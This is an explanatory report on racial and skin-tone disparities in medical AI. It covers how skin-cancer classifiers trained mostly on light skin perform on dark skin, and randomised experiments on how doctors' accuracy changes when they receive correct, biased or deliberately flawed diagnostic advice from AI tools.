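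Even an investigation into discrimination can overlook the choice of what to predict. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to an investigation with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators found a racial disparity in approvals and tried different combinations of inputs to find a less discriminatory model. Upstart had updated its model before they finished. Black and colleagues argue that examining every stage of the model's development might have produced a better model sooner, though nobody has tested this. They also surveyed research on fairness in machine learning and found that most of it concerned statistical modelling, with little on problem formulation.

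### Deciding what a good answer is

Teams that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often use a model that another company has trained. They may have no label to choose, but they still have to decide what counts as a good answer. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide. One had defined "useful" as "saves money or improves quality", and another had defined "engaging" as the quality of a story and its interactions. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials judged by feel.

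Ease of explanation also influenced these choices. A data scientist working on content moderation chose the F1 score because it gave colleagues one number to follow. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that deserved flagging with the share of abusive posts the system caught. A system that flags many harmless posts can have the same F1 as one that misses many abusive ones, so a team that looks only at F1 can choose which error to tolerate without noticing.

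Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person university team for 12 weeks in 2025 as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Like the CarCorp study, this was fieldwork by a researcher inside a single team and did not examine disparities between groups. The developers wrote criteria for good advice, revised them with teaching experts, and had a second language model grade the answers. If most answers got perfect marks on a criterion, the developers took this as a sign that the criterion might not be important and tried another that distinguished their chatbot from a rival model. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but lecturers may care a great deal about a standard that both models meet.

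The team's choice of training data shifted much as CarCorp's target had. The developers wanted to record real consultations, but this required consent and might have damaged the trust between lecturers and consultants. They staged a few conversations instead, but these produced too little material and the transcripts were untidy. Next they paid 18 experts to type advice to a simulated lecturer, which produced over 130 dialogues, still too few for training. Finally they generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on those. They were short of time, so they trained the chatbot on the synthetic dialogues without evaluating them first.

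## Skin-disease classifiers trained mostly on light skin

CarCorp's data scientists spent months looking for something they could predict, but teams that build skin-cancer classifiers already have a clear target, because a pathologist can examine a sample of a suspicious mole and determine whether it is cancer. Choosing the training images is harder. Most of the available images show light skin, and several research groups have tested the resulting classifiers on dark skin and tried to find out why they are less accurate there.

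### A scale made for predicting sunburn

Most of these studies describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. They range from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Dermatologists developed the scale to judge how likely a patient was to burn during ultraviolet phototherapy. According to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), the scale began with four types, and types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage.

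The scale is a poor measure of skin colour. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, point out that a person's type on the scale stays the same even if their skin darkens in the sun. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* cites a study in which only 42% of an ethnically diverse group matched any of the scale's definitions. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) cites research that found the scale of limited use for Asian, Arab and African-American patients.

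AI researchers often have only a photograph and cannot ask about sunburn, which adds another source of error. For *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) had annotators assign types to the 16,577 photographs in the Fitzpatrick 17k collection. They compared the annotators' choices with a dermatologist's on 312 of the photographs. The annotators matched the dermatologist on only 25% of type III images and 59% of type VI images, though they were within one type for 71% to 85%. Partly because of such disagreements, researchers often merge neighbouring types. Below, "light skin" means types I–II and "dark skin" means types V–VI, unless the researchers grouped the types differently.

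A program can also estimate skin tone from the pixels. The individual typology angle is arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π, where L is the lightness of the skin and b its yellowness, and a larger angle means lighter skin. Calculating the angle requires no human judgment, but the result varies with the lighting. In Fitzpatrick 17k, the best version of this method differed from the annotators' label by more than one Fitzpatrick type for about 30% of images. Shah and colleagues suggest replacing the Fitzpatrick scale with this angle or with the Monk scale, which has ten tones.

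They also tested whether coarse categories reduce accuracy, since the Fitzpatrick scale divides light skin more finely than dark skin. Using only the lighter types, they trained one model to tell cancers from benign growths on 165 images of types I–II, a second on 165 images of types III–IV, and a third on 165 images drawn from both groups. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random cancer above a random benign growth (0.5 for guessing). On types I–II, the specialised model had an AUC of 0.87 and the merged model 0.84. On types III–IV, the specialised model had an AUC of 0.89 and the merged model 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance. Broad categories for dark skin may also reduce accuracy for the people in them, but the experiment did not test this directly. The merged model also had only half as many images of each group to learn from, which may be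 enough to explain its lower AUC.

### From textbooks to image archives

Dermatologists learn what diseases look like partly from textbooks, which also have few pictures of dark skin. Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning*, audited four standard dermatology books and report that 10.5% of the pictures of skin showed types V–VI. Their counts ranged from 21 of 343 pictures in *Rook's Textbook of Dermatology* to 221 of 1,881 in *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*. They also built software, STAR-ED, that does such an audit in minutes, while an earlier count by hand took more than 100 hours.

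The images in Fitzpatrick 17k came from two online atlases, picture collections meant mainly for teaching. The dataset has 7,755 images of light skin and 2,168 of dark skin. It has no images of type VI skin for 25 of its 114 conditions. Only 2.7% of its 2,263 images of malignant growths show type VI skin, which is about 60 images for all kinds of skin cancer.

Hospitals are the other main source of images. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs the archive that many developers use, and its 2020 collection came from institutions in Spain, Austria, the United States and Australia. Most skin cancers occur in white people, so even a clinic in these countries that photographed every cancer it treated would collect few pictures of dark skin.

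*Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 open datasets, including ISIC, with 106,950 images in all. Only 2.1% of the images had a recorded Fitzpatrick skin type, so developers usually couldn't check accuracy by skin type. In an interview on MedicalResearch.com titled *Dermatology*, one of the researchers said that ten of the images with a recorded type showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

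The collections have grown roughly tenfold since then. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets containing 1,135,082 images. Skin types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. The 5.8% is mostly an estimate, because about 97% of the images had no recorded type and a model had to infer it. The researchers also found that the range of diseases shown on light skin kept growing over the years, while the range shown on dark skin stayed close to zero.

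### The Stanford test

Before 2022, no public test set contained biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built one for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), using lesions (abnormal patches or growths) that Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They searched the records for patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, and two dermatologists confirmed each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type from clinic notes and photographs.

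For each lesion on dark skin, the researchers looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. They required the two diagnoses to fall within the same three-year period so that the phone cameras would be of similar quality. The resulting dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 208 photographs of light skin (49 showing cancer), 207 of dark skin (48 showing cancer) and 241 of skin types III–IV, which the researchers did not match. Every label came from a pathologist's reading of a biopsy. Because doctors only biopsy lesions that look suspicious, the benign lesions in DDI are harder to classify than most benign lesions.

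The team tested three classifiers. ModelDerm, which is available online, was trained mostly on ordinary photographs of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm is the team's version of a well-known 2017 classifier, and HAM 10000 is named after its training set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a special magnifier. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 were both trained mostly on images of white patients. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and the team took their majority vote. The table gives the share of lesions that each classifier and the dermatologists' majority flagged as malignant.

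| | Cancers flagged, light skin | Cancers flagged, dark skin | Benign lesions flagged, light skin | Benign lesions flagged, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 62% | 32% |
| HAM 10000 | 2% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Dermatologists | 84% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

ModelDerm caught about 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin. HAM 10000 called nearly everything benign, because the researchers had set its cut-off using its original images and the cut-off did not suit the new ones. (The dermatologists' figures come from the paper's supplement. The main text of the preprint gives 72% and 59% for cancers.)

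ModelDerm and DeepDerm also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin, so part of the gap in missed cancers comes from the cut-off. A lower cut-off for dark skin would have caught more cancers but also flagged more harmless lesions. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so it gives a fairer comparison. The three models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test images but only 0.56 to 0.67 on all of DDI. The next table gives the AUC for each skin group, first for all lesions and then for common diseases only.

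| | All diseases, light skin | All diseases, dark skin | Common diseases, light skin | Common diseases, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm did no better than a coin toss.

### Separating the causes

The right half of the table tests one possible cause of the gap, a different mix of diseases. Rare cancers on dark skin often had no match on light skin, and in those cases the researchers used a different cancer. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin were. The models had learned mostly from common cancers, so the dark-skin images were a harder test. Once the researchers removed the uncommon diseases,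 ModelDerm's gap disappeared. DeepDerm's narrowed only from 0.11 to 0.09 and HAM 10000's from 0.15 to 0.13, so the mix of diseases explains little of the gap in these two. With only 16 cancers left on dark skin, though, each AUC for dark skin has a margin of error of about ±0.13 or more.

Faulty labels are another possible cause, because many developers train their models on dermatologists' opinions of photographs. Among common diseases, the dermatologists flagged 93% of cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. Their AUC was almost the same in both groups, which means they could tell cancers from benign lesions about equally well, but they were more reluctant to call a lesion on dark skin malignant. A model trained on such opinions would learn this statistical bias, just as a hiring model learns managers' low ratings of women.

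Hekler and colleagues, in an experiment cited by Daneshjou and colleagues, isolated the effect of labels by training one melanoma classifier on dermatologists' opinions and another on biopsy results. The classifier trained on opinions was significantly less accurate, though Daneshjou and colleagues report no breakdown by skin tone. Labels are unlikely to explain the gap in HAM 10000, because biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its training set.

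Poor photographs could also make dark skin harder to classify. The three dermatologists rated the quality of every DDI photograph and found no significant difference between light and dark skin, though a general quality score may miss problems specific to dark skin, such as redness that the camera does not capture. DeepDerm did worse on photographs with rulers or pen marks, but these were less common on dark skin, so they cannot explain why it performed worse there.

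Groh and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of skin tone in the training data. They trained one model only on light skin and another only on dark skin, then had both identify the condition in the same photographs of skin types III and IV. The light-skin model was right for 15.9% of type III images and 14.2% of type IV, and the dark-skin model was right for 9.1% and 12.9%. Random guessing among the 114 conditions would be right 0.9% of the time. The light-skin model therefore did worse on the darker type IV skin, while the dark-skin model did better. Because both models were tested on the same photographs, neither the quality of the photographs nor the diseases in them can explain this difference. It must come from the training images, either from their skin tones or from the diseases that happened to accompany those tones.

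A classifier is not always less accurate on skin types with few training images. Groh and colleagues trained a model on a random sample of the whole collection, and it correctly classified 28.9% of type V images but only 15.8% of type I images, although type V made up about 9% of the collection.

Two small experiments balanced their training images by skin tone and got opposite results. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on lighter skin and another on darker skin. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that each model had 150 images and that the lighter-skin model was better at telling melanoma from basal cell carcinoma. Shah and colleagues trained a single model on a balanced set of 165 images, and it had an AUC of 0.83 on light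 skin, 0.86 on types III–IV and 0.93 on dark skin. So equal numbers of images do not guarantee equal accuracy, and dark skin is not necessarily harder to classify. In sets this small, the particular diseases and photographs may affect accuracy more than skin tone does.

*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025), which used larger datasets, found that accuracy mostly rose with the number of training images of a similar skin tone. It also found that averages for a whole Fitzpatrick type concealed lower accuracy for people whose tone was unusual within that type. However, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review, concludes that published studies rarely make it possible to separate the effect of pigmentation from the effects of the mix of lesions, their location on the body, the camera and the selection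 of patients.

### Adding the missing images

Daneshjou and colleagues first tried to improve DeepDerm without new images. They retrained it with three methods designed to even out accuracy between groups, but the AUC gap rose from 0.11 to between 0.13 and 0.16. They had defined the groups by image source, because sources can differ in skin colour, artefacts and other confounding features. Grouping the images by skin tone would have been a more direct test.

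They then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000, continuing their training on new examples. They used 60% of DDI for training, 20% to choose between versions and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The gap closed in both models, with DeepDerm's average AUC rising to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's to 0.74 and 0.77. The team could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they had access only to its outputs.

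This experiment shows that a fairly small set of new images can remove a large disparity. But besides dark skin, the new images added uncommon diseases, biopsy-confirmed labels and the look of Stanford's phone photographs. A team could test how much the dark skin itself contributed by fine-tuning on the light-skin photographs alone and testing on dark skin. The gap might also reopen at another hospital, because the test images came from the same clinics as the training images and each split had only about ten cancers on dark skin to test on.

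Testing a classifier on a second dataset doesn't always show whether it will work at another hospital. Gröger and colleagues found that several public datasets with different names contain nearly the same kinds of images, and that some share images. A developer who trains on one and tests on another may believe that the model works on new patients when it has been tested only on patients similar to those in the training data.

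Other researchers have tried to generate the missing images with diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) applied this to seven conditions from Fitzpatrick 17k, and *DermDiff* (2025) used it for benign and malignant growths. But the generator needs examples too. If a collection has no picture of a condition on type VI skin, the generator must combine the condition as it looks on light skin with dark skin from other pictures. The result may look convincing and still be wrong, because many conditions look different on dark skin. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, cites evidence that generated skin images can be unreliable for diagnosis.

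General-purpose image generators can make the shortage worse. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, also from October 2026, tested several chatbots on skin-cancer surgery, and every picture from ChatGPT and Gemini showed white skin. Skin cancer in people of colour often appears in places that get little sun, such as the soles of the feet and under the nails, but only Claude mentioned melanoma under a nail in its written answers. Public image sets also lack enough images of nail diseases, which Gröger and colleagues identified as one of the clearest gaps in their atlas.

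### Newer models, and a gap that depends on the test

Across published studies, classifiers are still less accurate on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, pooled their results and found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. This gap is smaller than those in the Stanford test but similar to the one that remained in DeepDerm for common diseases.

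Patients can now send a photograph to a chatbot before they see a doctor, and tests of models that handle both images and text have given mixed results. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model missed more melanomas and raised more false alarms for melanoma on the darker skin types III–VI than on types I–II. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), a dermatologist graded answers from SkinGPT-4, a model built for dermatology. Its scores were lower for the darkest skin type than for the lightest, by 0.10 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.11 for usefulness to a doctor.

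Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no such decline in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. They picked 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone groups in MILK10k, a newer set of 5,240 lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and recorded skin tones. Using dermoscopic images alone, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis among its top three for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest. It correctly classified lesions as malignant or not in 63% of cases in the darkest group and 55% in the lightest. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences between groups on this second task.

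They suggest that recent advances in model design may have reduced the bias. Their test cannot confirm this, because they did not run an older model on the same images. The model's accuracy was also close to chance, which left little room for it to fall. Half of the 460 lesions were malignant, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 56% of the time. Adding an ordinary close-up photograph raised this to about 61%, still below the published results for dermatologists.

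MILK10k has few images of dark skin too. Its skin-tone labels run from 0 (darkest) to 5 (lightest), and only 111 of the 5,240 lesions fall in the two darkest classes. The darkest class has six lesions, too few to analyse separately, so Frederickson and colleagues merged it with the next one. It therefore remains unknown whether GPT-5.2 is as accurate on the darkest skin as on the lightest.

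## Doctors who take advice from diagnostic AI

A skin classifier that is equally accurate for everyone can still help some patients more than others, because a doctor decides whether to follow its advice. The hospital that used the cost-based score had no record of what its doctors would have done without it, but an experiment can record each doctor's diagnosis before and after the advice. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, using a classifier that worked about equally well on all skin tones. The advice made doctors more accurate overall, but among primary-care doctors it widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin.

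### An experiment with 848 doctors

The researchers imitated a common kind of remote care, in which a doctor receives a photograph and little else. On a website, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries diagnosed skin diseases from photographs in a set of 364. The set covered 46 diseases, but more than three-quarters of the photographs showed one of eight, including eczema, Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like a rash.

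For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely. If the classifier had a different suggestion, the doctor saw it and could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it. The website then showed the correct answer. The main results come from the first ten photographs diagnosed by each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who completed at least ten.

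The team trained the classifier on 31,219 varied images, since adding diverse images had closed the gap in the Stanford test. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of photographs of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin (types I–IV in this experiment). Its accuracy over the whole set was 47%. To see how doctors might respond to better tools in future, the researchers gave about half of them, chosen at random, suggestions from an artificially improved version instead. They had replaced 65% of the classifier's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%.

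Without advice, the dermatologists' lists included the right disease for 38% of photographs and the primary-care doctors' lists for 19%. These figures are low partly because the doctors had one photograph and no patient to question. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. The gap was seven points among primary-care doctors who said most or all of their patients were white. Dermatologists were also less likely to recommend a biopsy for T-cell lymphoma, which can be fatal, on dark skin than on light skin, and more likely to recommend one for eczema.

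The table shows how advice from the ordinary classifier changed accuracy on the eight main diseases.

| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists: first diagnosis is right | 27% | 36% |
| Dermatologists: right disease is on the list | 37% | 60% |
| Primary-care doctors: first diagnosis is right | 13% | 22% |
| Primary-care doctors: right disease is on the list | 17% | 47% |

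Doctors could list a fourth diagnosis after seeing the advice, but the extra place explains little of the gain. When the researchers replaced the third diagnosis with the suggestion, the lists still included the right disease for 59% and 46% of photographs. Primary-care doctors who used the improved classifier were four percentage points more accurate on the first diagnosis than unaided dermatologists.

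### Equally good advice, unequal gains

Advice from the ordinary classifier widened the primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points, both for the first diagnosis and for the full list. The classifier was no worse on dark skin, and the doctors judged the same photographs before and after the advice. The extra disparity therefore arose when the doctors combined the advice with their own judgment.

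One possible explanation, which Groh and colleagues propose but did not test, is that the advice prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a red or pink bull's-eye rash on light skin, but the rash may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A doctor who knows only the red version has little basis for judging whether the suggestion is right.

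Such uncertainty could widen the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor sees 100 photographs of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and at first correctly diagnoses 15 of the light-skin cases and 12 of the dark-skin cases. In each group, the classifier then suggests the right answer for 40 of the cases the doctor missed. If the doctor accepts 12 of these suggestions for light skin but only 7 for dark skin, the number of correct diagnoses rises to 27 and 19. Both groups benefit from the advice, but the gap between them grows from 3 percentage points to 8.

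The gap among dermatologists did not grow detectably, but this does not prove that they responded differently from primary-care doctors. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the effect of advice on the gap differed by four points for the first diagnosis, which chance could easily explain (P = 0.227). For the full list, it differed by eight points, and the evidence of a real difference was stronger (P = 0.034).

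The layout of the screen also affected the doctors' diagnoses. The researchers randomly varied the order of the website's three buttons. When "Update my top prediction" was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often and more often just added the suggestion to their list. Their top diagnosis after advice was also right less often, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care doctors, so the order of the buttons made about as much difference to it as the advice itself. The order did not change how often doctors ignored a suggestion, and the researchers found no sign that it affected the gap between skin tones.

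### How doctors responded to the classifier's mistakes

When the classifier was wrong, the doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. The accuracy of the first diagnosis fell by 1.2 points in both groups, a drop that could be due to chance. Doctors were more likely to follow wrong advice when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong. In those cases, dermatologists put the wrong suggestion first 10% of the time and primary-care doctors 14%. This did not lower their accuracy, since they were already wrong, but in a clinic one wrong diagnosis can be more dangerous than another.

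The rate of harm was low partly because the doctors started with few correct diagnoses. Primary-care doctors were right first time for only 13% of photographs. If they were about as accurate on the photographs that the classifier got wrong, a drop of 1.2 percentage points would mean losing about a tenth of their correct diagnoses.

The doctors also seem to have adjusted their trust to the tool's accuracy. On 236 photographs, the ordinary and improved classifiers gave the same suggestion. Dermatologists changed their lists in response 40% of the time with the ordinary classifier and 47% with the improved one. The figures for primary-care doctors were 54% and 61%. The website had told them only that the AI was not perfectly accurate, so they presumably learned how good it was from the correct answer shown after each photograph.

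### Deliberately biased models, with and without explanations

Wrong advice did much more harm in an experiment with hospital staff. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states online. Each participant received descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

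The first two cases came without AI advice and provided a baseline. The next six came with a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. (The ninth case came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.)

The researchers also randomly chose about half the clinicians to see explanations with the ratings. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the explanations as heatmaps, coloured patches over the X-ray that mark the areas that most influenced the model. The patches marked relevant parts of the lungs for the standard model, but signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, for the age-biased one. US regulators had hoped that clinicians could catch faulty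 models by reviewing explanations like these.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from it in percentage points.

| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

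Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the biased advice mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Sarah Jabbour told the outlet that the team had made the faults in the heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice them.

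Several differences may explain why wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11 points here and by about one point in the skin experiment. The dermatologists and primary-care doctors wrote down their own diagnoses before they saw the classifier's, and they learned the right answer after each photograph, so they could see how often the classifier was wrong. The hospital clinicians also started with much higher accuracy, so theirs had more room to fall.

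### Other evidence on explanations

Heatmaps have also added little to good advice. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

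*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations of the AI's advice helped, but it tested only correct advice. If a tool is always right, an explanation that makes people trust it more will look useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

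Written reasons may work better than heatmaps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared different kinds of written explanation in a radiology experiment. Doctors were better at finding and correcting the language model's errors when it gave its reasoning for the diagnosis. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not why. Written reasoning contains claims that a doctor can check against the scan, though it would help less if the model gave fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

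### Experience and time pressure

Experienced doctors resist wrong AI advice better than novices do, but it still makes them less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often.

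*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined experience and time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

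In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. An expert who first estimated 20% tumour cells and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%. One method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so if a sample really has 20%, an estimate of 29% could send it for a test that misses a mutation. Moving towards the AI's figure was not a mistake in itself, because it is reasonable to give advice about half the weight if the adviser is independent and about as good as oneself.

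The advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The results look less favourable around the 25% threshold, because the experts gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected an error. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they moved to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Some of the 38 changes might have happened without AI, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. The experiment had no second unaided round for comparison.

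Experts gave up correct answers equally often with and without a countdown, 19 times each. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on it less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

Time pressure can also have the opposite effect. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier pathology experiment by Rosbach's group in which experts held to a mistaken estimate more firmly when the AI agreed with it. Time pressure weakened this effect. Counting only the correct answers that doctors give up would miss this harm, because the doctor was wrong from the start.

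### Training and warnings for users of chatbots

Doctors trained to judge a chatbot's answers can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

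Expert graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Using the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used it.

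The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from being misled with the loss of useful help, so it doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than none. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it.

Warnings attached to individual answers show more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both based on the average of three other language models' ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations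 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two measures together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error. They may do this well when a researcher has planted a serious mistake in one model's answer, but less well when all the models have learned the same bias from similar data.

### Good advice that doctors ignore

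Doctors also lose accuracy when they reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a language model alongside their usual reference sources, while the others had only those sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

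Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even when they know it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. So experience may protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them less willing to take any advice. A hospital that told its staff to be more sceptical of AI advice could prevent some errors and cause others. It would need to know how often its doctors reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, and whether either rate differs between groups of patients.

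### From simulated cases to clinics

All of these experiments used simulated decisions that affected no patient's health. A single photograph also holds much less information than a visit, where a doctor can ask about symptoms and examine the skin in better light. However, Groh and colleagues point out that doctors often receive patients' photographs with little context and must decide whether to see the patients. Their experiment is closer to this task than to an appointment.

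The mistakes in these experiments were also unusually frequent. The ordinary skin classifier was wrong about half the time, and the trials with ChatGPT put errors in half of the recommendations. Doctors who see so many mistakes may become warier than they would be in a clinic. With a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases, they might stop checking and be more likely to miss each mistake. The ten-second countdown also does not closely resemble a long list of waiting patients, which is the usual source of time pressure in pathology.

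Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), most randomised studies of diagnostic help from language models have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live conversations. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial with real patients. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to tell from clinical notes which doctors had received its help. They did little better than guessing, and found no significant differences between the groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

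This suggests that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It does not show how they would have responded to a serious error, because the researchers compared whole groups of notes, and a few misleading answers would hardly have changed the overall pattern.

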